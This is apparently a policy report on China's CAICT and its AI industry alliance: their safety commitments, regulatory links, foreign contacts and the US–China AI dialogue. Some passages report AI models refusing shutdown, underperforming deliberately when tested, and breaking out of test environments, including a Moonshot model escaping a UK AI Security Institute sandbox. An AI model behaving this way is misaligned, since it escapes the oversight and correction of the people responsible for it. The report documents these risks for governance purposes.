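Some other commitments are easier for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a description of its model that mentions limitations and risks, as the fifth commitment requires. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

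### Later rounds and broken promises

There seems to have been no second round of disclosures, although a notice on a Chinese website could easily have been missed abroad. At the next World AI Conference, in July 2026, CnAISDA organised an evening discussion of frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. The agenda included evaluation and standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Companies may have discussed their commitments there, but the meeting was closed, so it gave the public no way to check them.

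The following day, Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks, a development more useful to outsiders. Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026, in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*). The platform can show whether models are becoming more dangerous while their developers say they are managing the risks, but not whether a company has a safety team or an emergency plan.

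Neither Chinese text contains a complaints procedure, a compliance deadline or a way to expel a signatory. There is no public case of the alliance criticising a company for breaking a commitment. Companies might still comply to avoid embarrassing CAICT and MIIT, or losing a customer who had read the commitments. Binding regulation also followed earlier pledges made through the alliance, which gives companies a reason to prepare even if nobody enforces the current promises.

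Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct solution, in which Chinese regulators would make registration of a model depend on a published policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and on tests for catastrophic risks. This would add the part of the Seoul commitments that the alliance left out and give officials a reason to check it.

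## How do the two bodies carry business between companies and the Chinese government?

CAICT and the alliance pass MIIT's priorities to companies and bring companies' technical knowledge and suggestions to officials. They do this best on subjects that MIIT controls. But most binding rules on AI safety come from CAC, the internet regulator, which has used the alliance for advice without depending on it. Companies can therefore learn from the alliance's work that a rule is coming, as they could with recommendation algorithms, even when the idea for the rule came from elsewhere.

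### What comes down from the ministry

Ministry officials use the alliance's plenaries to tell members what they want. In February 2026, for example, Gan Xiaobin of MIIT asked for new security tools. Working groups turn such requests into products that companies can use or initiatives they can sign. At the February meeting, the alliance announced a joint initiative on "green" AI and released six products, according to SESEC. The products included a tool for comparing AI hardware and software, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark and a report on AI agents in insurance.

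The alliance must have started work on these products well before Gan's speech. MIIT supervises CAICT year-round, so the secretariat probably knows what officials want long before the plenary. Everyone else learns it from the speeches, though members have many other chances to find out, since the alliance held 223 events in 2025.

MIIT can also turn a priority into an industry standard, which carries more weight than an alliance specification. In March 2026 it asked for comments on 121 planned standards, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). One of them covers the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. Because Wei Kai holds senior posts in both the alliance and MIIT's AI standards committee, a good alliance specification can more easily become an industry standard.

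### What goes up from companies

Companies send examples, test data and comments on drafts to the government through the two bodies. In one of the best-documented requests, a committee of the alliance asked companies in January 2020 to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes, and to add any recommendations. Officials want this kind of help because CAC, despite its long experience of controlling online content, has limited expertise of its own in the technical and legal details of AI (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*).

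In return, companies could by 2020 obtain a certificate through the alliance, based on the same committee's draft requirements for news recommendation. The certificate gave companies a sense of where the rules were heading and helped them sell to government buyers, though it did not fully protect them from regulators.

Large companies have other ways to lobby. Sheehan credits Chinese technology companies with persuading regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis", but he does not say that they worked through the alliance. The change only partly helped them, because CAC's rules on deep synthesis also cover ordinary AI-generated text, images and audio, which matter much more to most companies than face-swapping.

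CAC may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation, and it sometimes asks outsiders to draft parts of the text. It then circulates the draft to other ministries, publishes it for comment, and circulates a revised version. A company's suggestion could therefore reach CAC through a CAICT expert, through MIIT's comments, or in the company's own submission. Outside observers can rarely tell which of these led CAC to change the text.

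### The 2019 pledge and the rules that followed

Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the alliance's involvement in a subject has foreshadowed regulation in the past. He cites CAICT-led groups that made recommendations and wrote a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. He says the recommendations "formed the foundation" for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

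This account seems to treat two pledges as one. The alliance published a general pledge on AI for comment on 31 May 2019. Its 18 articles, which New America translated, cover subjects such as fairness, privacy and human control. None mentions recommendation algorithms or deepfakes.

The other pledge applied to recommendation algorithms and came from the alliance's Cyberspace Technical Committee, which CAICT led with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture".

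CAC had told the alliance to create this committee, and it already had strong views on the subject. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, said that his popular news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's main newspaper rebutted him that month, and in April 2018 CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The main events after that were these:

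- **Early 2019:** CAC has the alliance set up the committee. In February a video with one actress's face swapped for another's goes viral.
- **May 2019:** The alliance publishes its general pledge.
- **November and December 2019:** CAC issues two early sets of rules. One requires labels on deepfakes, and the other tells platforms to promote approved content.
- **December 2020:** The party's Central Committee lists recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects that need regulation.
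- **December 2021:** CAC, MIIT and two other agencies sign the rules on recommendation algorithms.
- **November 2022:** CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security sign the rules on deep synthesis.

#### Comparing the clauses

If the two regulations were based on the alliance's work, their main clauses should resemble it in ways that are hard to explain otherwise. The table compares eight of these clauses with that work. Sheehan's description of the committee's work draws on a slide deck, so the committee may have discussed more than appears here.

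| Clause in the final rules | General pledge, 2019 | Committee's work, 2019–20 | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can switch off recommendations | Nothing | Respect for users' right to choose | CAC's rules of December 2019 |
| Platforms spread "positive energy" | Nothing | A "positive and healthy" culture | The campaign against Toutiao |
| Users can get an explanation if an algorithm greatly affects their rights | Algorithms should be explainable | Nothing known | National AI principles of June 2019 |
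| No use of algorithms for monopoly | Efforts to break "platform monopolies" | Nothing known | The market regulator |
| Fair pay and rest for workers whom algorithms schedule | Retraining for people who lose jobs to AI | Nothing known | A magazine exposé of 2020 |
| Companies file their algorithms in a registry | Nothing | Nothing known | Scholars, perhaps following New York City |
| Labels on synthetic media | Nothing | A collection of deepfake tools | CAC's rules of November 2019 |
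| Reminders to get consent before editing a face | General privacy protection | Nothing known | Civil code amendments of 2019 |

The general pledge has clear counterparts to only two clauses, on explanations and monopoly, and the history of the monopoly clause suggests that it did not come from the pledge. The clause was missing from CAC's draft of August 2021 but appeared in the final version, which the market regulator co-signed. Sheehan thinks the regulator asked for it, which makes sense because the regulator was then pursuing several large platforms for unfair competition.

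Both ideas were also widely shared in 2019. On 17 June a national expert committee, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), published principles that called for explainable AI and warned against data and platform monopolies. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that experts expected those principles to guide lawmakers. Three weeks earlier, research institutes and an industry league had released the Beijing AI Principles. The league's members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, all vice-chairs of the alliance (China Daily, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation*, 2019). Three such texts appeared in 24 days, some of them from the same companies, so a resemblance between the general pledge and a later law is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

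The committee's work matches the rules on recommendation algorithms much more closely, since it included both user choice and the promotion of approved content. But CAC had commissioned that work, and CAC put both ideas into its own rules of December 2019. The committee's work and the later regulation are probably similar mainly because CAC wanted the same things from both.

The timing of the deepfake rules fits poorly with Singer's account. CAC required labels on deepfakes in November 2019, two months before the committee asked companies for examples and recommendations. The committee had existed for most of that year, so its members might have suggested labels earlier, but Sheehan's simpler explanation is that CAC rushed to respond to a public outcry that autumn over a face-swapping app called Zao.

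The committee could still have influenced details that comparing clauses would not reveal. For example, engineers from the platforms could have told officials which controls were practical. Sheehan, whose judgement is more modest than Singer's, says the committee gave CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible rules.

#### Was it a useful warning?

A company can benefit from watching the alliance even if the alliance did not cause the rules that follow. Someone who followed the committee in 2020 could have predicted, about a year before CAC published its draft, that CAC would regulate recommendation algorithms, give users more choice and demand approved content. That is enough time to design a switch for turning recommendations off.

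The same person would have had no warning about delivery workers' pay or the algorithm registry, which CAC later used as the basis for much of its system for supervising AI.

This is also only one case, and Singer chose it because regulation followed. The alliance publishes dozens of specifications a year, far more than the binding AI rules China issues, so most of its work can't be a sign of imminent regulation. The committee was a better sign than most because CAC had asked for it.

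Shi Lin of CAICT, who led the Cyberspace Technical Committee, also headed the alliance's Security and Safety Governance Committee when it began in September 2023. He had already run a project for CAC, so the safety committee probably has some contacts there, though nothing shows that CAC commissioned the committee's work.

### Who makes the binding decisions?

MIIT promotes and oversees the industry, while CAC regulates what AI services offer the public. They sometimes issue documents together, as in May 2026, when they and the state's main economic planner published guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. CAICT could have advised MIIT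 on the text.

CAICT has a smaller part in most of the other work on AI safety:

| Subject | Who leads | CAICT's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public generative AI services | CAC | None in the formal procedure |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, under CAC's guidance | Not named in the announcement |
| Mandatory security standard for AI agents | CAC, through TC260 | Not a named drafter |
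| MIIT's own AI standards | MIIT | Close links through the alliance |
| Safety benchmarks for industry | Two MIIT institutes, separately | Runs one of the two |

#### The Governance Framework

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The framework classifies risks and recommends ways to reduce them. Although the framework is not a law, its ideas pass into national standards, then into rules for particular industries and finally into companies' own procedures, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026).

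TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals with loss of control much more directly than CAICT's published tests do. It describes models that refused to shut down, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI might improve itself in ways people can't predict or control. According to OhmyNews, the framework's appendix on agents calls for each agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and for a person to approve high-risk actions.

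The framework also shows how broad the word *anquan* is. Its list of inherent risks includes "individual countries" cutting off supplies of chips and software. American officials who agree with the passages on shutdown would be unlikely to accept that supply cutoffs belong on the list.

*《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), published on 新华网, the website of China's state news agency, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre as two of the organisations that wrote the framework. OhmyNews reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies wrote it. CAICT may be among them, and its experts sit on TC260's working groups, but CAC guided the project and TC260 ran it.

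#### The standard for agents

China is also writing a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, unlike its 2025 standard for generative AI, which is only recommended. The state standards administration, 国家标准委 (2026), ordered it on 27 June. TC260 has 18 months to finish it, so it should be ready around the end of 2027. The plan includes an official English version.

The notice names China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national centre for responding to computer emergencies as drafters. CAICT is not a drafter, but it knows at least two of the three well. China Mobile is a vice-chair of the alliance, and the standardization institute helped to found it.

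The standardization institute is part of MIIT, so the ministry can influence the standard without using CAICT. With more than 30 partners, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, the institute also led a series of standards on how agents identify themselves and communicate, according to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026). The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the market regulator plans to eventually make the part on identity codes mandatory. The institute is now a more important MIIT contact than CAICT on agents.

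TC260 also issued guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). Later that month it invited comments on a draft about how agents exchange information with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

Foreign companies can respond to such drafts without going through CAICT. USITO, an American technology industry group, gathered views on seven other TC260 drafts through its *Call for Comments* (2026). Those drafts were open for comment until 25 October.

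CAICT could still be hired to assess safety under rules it did not write, since Chinese standards let developers use third parties for this work, according to The Straits Times. But it would have no more power to change those rules than any other laboratory.

#### A rival benchmark inside MIIT

CAICT's clearest competitor is the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, the other MIIT institute with a safety benchmark. It began recruiting partners on 13 July 2026, and applications were apparently due the next day. The short deadline suggests that the centre already had some partners in mind.

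The centre plans to test models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to the South China Morning Post. Automated tools will feed the models large numbers of unusual inputs, and people will oversee the tests. CAICT's benchmark covers several of the same subjects.

The centre's benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the TC260 requirements that companies must address when they register with CAC. The two lists seem very likely to match, since the centre helped draft the 2025 version of the requirements. If they do, a developer preparing for registration may find the new benchmark more useful than CAICT's, though CAICT has several years of testing experience and an existing question bank.

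It is unclear why MIIT has two safety benchmarks. The ministry may want its institutes to compete, or it may just not have stopped two of them from pursuing the same business. Either way, CAICT does not speak for the whole ministry on AI testing.

CAICT also competes with other bodies to collect commitments from companies. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents handle personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business and 27 other companies were among the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The pact already has more signatories than the alliance's safety commitments, which 22 companies have signed.

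### How far can a message to CAICT travel?

The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. A foreign evaluator might want to share such a finding. Suppose the institute had explained to CAICT how this happened.

CAICT's engineers could have tried to reproduce the problem and added it to their benchmark. They could also have used the alliance to warn other developers and propose a specification for safer test environments. MIIT officials might have heard about the problem too, since they attend the alliance's meetings and supervise CAICT. These steps are all well within CAICT's normal work, although it doesn't have to pass on what a foreigner tells it.

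CAICT could not have ordered Moonshot to fix or withdraw the model. It also has no power over decisions such as the one on Manus, which makes AI agents. In spring 2026 the government's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A company in that position might get useful advice from CAICT about how officials see agents, but it would still need to persuade the review office.

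A message to CAICT might reach CAC, particularly if CAC has asked for advice on the subject. The events of 2019 show that the connection can work, but CAC started that exchange. There is no public example of CAICT passing a foreign company's safety concern to CAC and getting a rule changed. The company might never find out if this happened, because CAC does most of its drafting in private.

The two bodies have weaker ties to the **security ministries**. CAICT has some contacts in the Ministry of Public Security, one of whom co-wrote its 2025 governance report, but no known channel to the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. If Anthropic gave CAICT technical reassurance about Mythos, CAICT's specialists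 might find it convincing, but Chen's ministry would have little reason to rely on their opinion. Companies also can't count on CAICT, a state institute, to withhold information from the security services if they ask for it.

The party leadership sets the direction and leaves most of the details to others. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". A foreign developer could quote this to CAICT when proposing joint work on shutdown tests, but it could not expect CAICT to pass the results to Xi.

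Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes reached the Central Committee nearly two years after CAC asked the alliance to study them. Sheehan credits CAC, which had made itself the leading regulator of both and pushed them up the party's agenda.

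## What safety contacts have foreign companies and evaluators had with them?

CAICT's best-documented contacts with foreigners on AI safety came through three reports from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that brings together companies, universities and technical bodies. The listed contributors include British academics, a French safety non-profit and Nokia's Shanghai company, but no Western frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The reports contain sensible ideas about testing but describe no joint tests by the contributors. Public accounts of the AI dialogue that the Chinese and American governments began in September 2026 do not mention CAICT.

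### Five kinds of contact

Contacts differ in how much each side learns about the other's work. From the shallowest to the deepest, the two sides might:

1. Speak at or attend the same event.
2. Contribute to the same report.
3. Exchange test methods, in enough detail for each to repeat the other's tests.
4. Test the same model together and compare results.
5. Sign a standing agreement to keep working together.

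Suppose CAICT finds that disguised requests for malicious code succeed against a model 30 percent of the time, while a British laboratory gets 10 percent. Neither can tell why if they have only spoken at the same events, but exchanging methods might show that CAICT used cleverer disguises, or that its judges counted half-finished code as a success.

A standing agreement comes last because it outlasts changes of staff, but what it covers matters more than having one. The alliance's 2025 memorandum with GSMA, for example, does not include safety testing, so a safety evaluator would learn more from an afternoon of comparing test questions.

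### The two safety reports

The World Internet Conference has a committee on AI, with separate programmes for safety and standards. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, leads the safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The programme published reports in November 2025 and November 2026.

Two CAICT researchers, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Hu leads the governance group of the alliance's safety committee. The foreign contributors included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Vincent Müller of the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, and people from the Cloud Security Alliance, Nokia Shanghai Bell and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations.

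The paper proposes a global system for AI safety centred on the United Nations. It also criticises countries that use export controls and "technological blockades", which it says leave less room for cooperation. An American company would find it awkward to publicly endorse this criticism. The chapters cover risks, institutions and responsibilities, and none is devoted to test methods.

#### More about testing in 2026

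The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is much closer to an evaluator's work. CAICT had six people on the list, up from two, including Hu, Guo and Wei Kai, who also holds a senior post in the alliance. The list also included Bao Chenfu of Baidu, who is on the expert panel of the alliance's safety committee. Of the 17 corporate groups that first signed the 2024 Commitments, nine had people on the list, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax.

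The foreign newcomers included the British Standards Institution (BSI); AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety; and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Nokia's Shanghai company was again the only large foreign company.

The writers recommend that testers in different countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only later explore recognising each other's results. They make several practical suggestions:

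- Agree on how to classify risks, set test conditions and present results.
- Build benchmarks together, and red-team models together under controlled conditions.
- Separate what a model can do from the risk that remains once its developer has added safeguards.
- Check companies' safety promises against their records and their models' behaviour, and explore technical checks such as audits that protect private data.
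- Name specialists in each country whom others can contact about incidents, and set deadlines for responding.

The third suggestion would address a weakness in CAICT's published safety tests, which mostly show whether a model's safeguards worked. The report also recommends that evaluators explain their uncertainties and conflicts of interest. CAICT staff contributed to the report, but the institute does not yet follow its advice. CAICT doesn't publish the number of questions behind its hallucination rates, and it tests companies that belong to the alliance it helps to run.

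On severe risks, the paper goes further than the 2024 Commitments. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut down the system. It also says that frontier developers have made joint commitments on capability thresholds and release decisions. Its footnote cites both the Seoul Commitments and the alliance's, but only the Seoul text contains those two promises.

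The report deliberately leaves out military AI. Its main new research is a survey of 24 countries' preparations, which used public information and involved no original model testing. The survey found that only six countries had fairly settled arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

#### What a name on the list means

Both contributor lists mix members of the safety programme and invited experts with people who supplied text or comments, so a listed person could have contributed anything from a long draft to a short email. All members of the two writing groups came from Chinese institutions, and none came from CAICT.

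The 2026 report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country. The list includes six CAICT staff, but this does not mean that CAICT or SaferAI has agreed to joint testing. Both reports only just count as the second kind of contact.

### The standards report that CAICT drafted

CAICT had a much bigger part in the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a Chinese-language report on AI standards around the world. Wei Kai led the report with John Higgins, chairman of the International AI Governance Association, and CAICT's AI institute drafted it with the conference's staff. The drafters included Hu Naying and Shi Lin, the first head of the alliance's safety committee, so foreigners who commented on the text dealt with people a safety evaluator would want to meet.

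Most of the foreign contributors work on standards or testing, at BSI, the ITU's standards arm, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Shanghai testing company of Germany's TÜV SÜD. Nokia Shanghai Bell and the chip designer Arm China also contributed. As in the alliance itself, foreign companies took part through their Chinese businesses, and none is a frontier developer.

SESEC, the European standards project, also contributed. Its accounts of the alliance's plenaries are among the few detailed ones in English. Its working relationship with CAICT may help it get that information, but is also a reason for some caution about its more flattering judgements of the alliance.

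The drafters identify four obstacles to common standards:

- Technology changes faster than standards do.
- The AI industry has many parts with different interests.
- Governments regulate AI in different ways.
- Poorer countries have little influence.

They add that technical performance standards have advanced faster than safety standards, partly because countries need longer to agree on safety. They hope certificates based on international standards will spare companies from repeating the same tests in every market.

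In one of their examples, from 2023, Singapore and the United States matched the parts of AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, to those of an American framework for managing AI risks. The two frameworks stayed separate, but a company that had followed one could see how much of the other it had already covered. CAICT and a foreign institute could compare their safety tests in the same way.

Common standards would not solve every problem. The FCC opened a case against CAICT's radio laboratory two months before the report came out, even though the laboratory already worked under a common standard.

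No chapter of the report is devoted to testing models for severe risks. The appendix covers company practices in areas such as privacy, data and risk management.

### How deep the known contacts go

CAICT and the alliance have had other dealings with foreign organisations, but those that involved a standing arrangement were not about AI safety.

| Date | Contact | Foreign side | Kind of contact | Subject or result |
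|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Authorisation of a CAICT laboratory | Orange | Standing arrangement | 5G antenna tests |
| June 2025 | Memorandum with the alliance | GSMA | Standing agreement | Sharing expertise and case studies on industrial AI |
| July 2025 | Launch of the 2025 Framework | Scientists in the audience, including Geoffrey Hinton | Same event | Commitments for Chinese companies |
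| November 2025 | First safety report | Academics, Nokia Shanghai Bell and others | Same report | Proposal for a UN-centred system |
| November 2025 | Standards report | ITU, BSI, TÜV SÜD's Shanghai company and others | Same report, with CAICT as co-leader | Review of standards and proposals for linking them |
| November 2026 | Second safety report | SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, BSI and others | Same report | Proposals for joint evaluations |

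None of the safety contacts goes beyond the second kind. CAICT and foreigners probably worked together most on the standards report, because CAICT's own staff wrote it and had to deal with the comments. The foreign contributors to the 2026 safety report were more relevant, but CAICT was only one of dozens of contributors.

### What the documents do not show

None of these documents records a Western frontier developer giving CAICT a model for a safety test, or CAICT and a foreign evaluator testing a model together for severe risks or exchanging test questions. CAICT's Fangsheng tests of American models are not evidence of such contact, because a tester can run them through an ordinary API without the developer's help.

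Staff from CAICT and Western developers may well meet in standards bodies. According to the standards report, experts from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei are regularly active in organisations such as the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization. The ITU already has a standard on evaluating AI agents. Debating such a standard comes close to exchanging test methods, though the report does not name the companies that worked on this one.

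In July 2026, MIIT, the ministry above CAICT, warned through its vulnerability database of a "backdoor" in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Anthropic had acknowledged adding tracking code, which it said was meant to stop others from copying its models without permission. The newspaper does not mention any discussion between Anthropic and the ministry before the warning. A working contact at CAICT might have let Anthropic explain the code to technical staff first, but the ministry would still have decided whether to issue the warning.

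The three reports contain only scattered evidence about CAICT's dealings with other foreign bodies:

- **British and American government institutes:** The writers of the 2026 safety report cite work by Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI, but neither institute has anyone on the contributor lists. Both take part in an international network whose members have tested models together. China was not a founding member.
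- **MLCommons:** The drafters of the standards report mention this industry group as a source of open benchmarks. This shows that they know of its work, but nothing more.
- **Singapore's testing bodies:** The reports describe their work, but none of their staff are listed as contributors.
- **The ITU:** Two people from its standards arm contributed to the standards report.
- **The BRICS AI centre:** It is not on the lists. The BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which contributed to both 2025 reports, is a different body.

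A contributor list shows little about private meetings or agreements between two organisations, so CAICT could have dealt with any of these bodies elsewhere.

### Does CAICT take part in the US–China dialogue?

On 20 September 2026, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They mainly discussed trade, but also AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry later announced that He Lifeng and Bessent would establish an AI dialogue within the existing trade talks. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

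Public accounts differ on when the dialogue began. The commerce ministry counted the September exchange as the first session and promised another by the end of November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first.

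The proposed topics would suit technical staff. Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAICT has more experience with general model testing than with testing for those severe risks.

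CAICT does not appear in these accounts, but they include little detail about who does the technical work. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

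CAICT's engineers could therefore be helping the Chinese delegation without any public mention. But the officials leading the talks come from the trade side of government and could get technical advice elsewhere. They could ask CnAISDA, the network that China presents to foreign safety institutes, and CAICT might then take part as a member. They could also ask the Shanghai AI Lab, which has published more on severe risks, or the technical bodies under CAC.

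Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The World Internet Conference's 2026 safety report does not cover that subject. The Chinese government also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

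The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Even if CAICT joins later sessions, a company would have no automatic right to attend or to use the incident channel, because both belong to the two governments. A company is more likely to benefit indirectly, because CAICT's staff might feel freer to discuss testing with foreigners once their own government has done so.

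### Is the channel unused or just private?

Both sides would have reasons to keep serious safety contact private. A developer would not want to disclose a weakness in an unreleased model, and an American company could face political trouble at home for working with a Chinese state institute. CAICT withholds most company names from its safety results. Some relevant meetings in China are closed, including CnAISDA's discussion of frontier safety in July 2026.

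But CAICT and its partners have publicised fairly modest contacts, such as the antenna tests for Orange and the plan to collect case studies with GSMA. A safety test of a Western frontier model would be much bigger news and would help CAICT attract other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also have little commercial reason to take CAICT's tests, because they do not offer their models in China.

People who work with CAICT also describe direct cooperation as something that still needs to start. At a World Internet Conference seminar in Beijing in July 2026, John Higgins suggested setting up direct dialogue between leading AI laboratories, governments, companies and universities. Higgins had led the standards report with Wei Kai, so he would probably have known about any regular channel between CAICT and Western developers, though not necessarily about a secret one. Four months later, the 2026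 safety report still recommended that testers begin by exchanging methods.

How much the lack of public evidence means depends on the kind of contact. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent belief that a Western developer has given CAICT a model to test, and thinks that such a test would leave a public trace 70 percent of the time. If a thorough search finds no trace, the chance that the test happened is

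chance = p × (1 − t) / (p × (1 − t) + 1 − p)

where p is the starting belief and t is the chance of a trace. With these numbers, the chance falls from 50 to 23 percent. A private conversation might leave a trace only 10 percent of the time, so the same search would lower that chance only from 50 to 47 percent.

The inputs to this estimate are guesses, and the result also depends on how well people have looked. CAICT publishes mostly in Chinese, and much of the work in standards bodies gets no press coverage. If a search would miss evidence of a joint test half the time, finding nothing should lower the estimated chance that one took place only to 39 percent.

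Probably no Western frontier developer has submitted a model to CAICT for a safety test, but CAICT's staff have quite likely talked privately with foreign evaluators about testing. Hu Naying and Guo Sumin worked on all three World Internet Conference reports, as did people from the Cloud Security Alliance, and at least one of their foreign colleagues has probably asked how CAICT tests models. Such conversations would not show how CAICT handles a foreign company's confidential results, or whether it would pass on a warning about a dangerous model.

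## How should a foreign company or evaluator approach them, and when should it go elsewhere?

CAICT and the alliance are good first contacts for a company that needs to know what MIIT will expect of its products. They are also reasonable contacts for an evaluator who wants to compare tests of coding models or tests for false answers, but the Shanghai AI Lab has published more on severe risks. Anyone who finds a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model should tell the developer before CAICT, and assume that anything either one learns may reach MIIT. Evaluators can also download many Chinese models and test them without asking anyone.

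### Which Chinese organisation is good at what?

The ratings below are rough judgements from public evidence. Independence here means independence from both the government and AI developers.

| Contact | Technical depth | Access to developers | Access to government | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT and the alliance | Broad, but little published on severe risks | Very wide, through the members | Strong in MIIT, weaker elsewhere | Low |
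| CnAISDA | Depends on which member does the work | Indirect | Well-connected senior advisers | Low |
| Shanghai AI Lab | High, including weapons-related risks | Good among researchers | Some, as a government-backed lab | Limited, since it also develops AI |
| Beijing-AISI | Hard to judge | Unclear | Some | Limited |
| Concordia AI | Good on models already released | Good, but without authority | Modest | The highest of the five |
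| The developer itself | Best on its own model | Direct | Through its regulators | None |

Two studies have assessed CAICT as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. One, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, reviewed public sources in 2024 and identified five promising institutions. It recommended CAICT for evaluations, TC260 for standards, and a Tsinghua institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for international cooperation. It recommended the Shanghai AI Lab for research, evaluations and international cooperation.

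The researchers recommended CAICT because it had run third-party tests of AI systems since 2018 and probably had influence over companies through the alliance. Both are still good reasons. They also thought that CAICT's tests for "anti-human inclinations" might indicate concern about loss of control, but CAICT has published little on that subject since. Their recommendation is therefore stronger for everyday risks than for severe ones.

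*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, names CAICT as one of three CnAISDA members that have done substantial work on safety evaluations. It also warns that the quality and nature of such work are sometimes unclear. Elmgren and Guest also wrote the 2024 study, so the two favourable assessments are not independent.

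#### CnAISDA

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing organisations. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, including in talks with foreign safety institutes. It showed few signs of taking on work inside China, and it did not test models itself.

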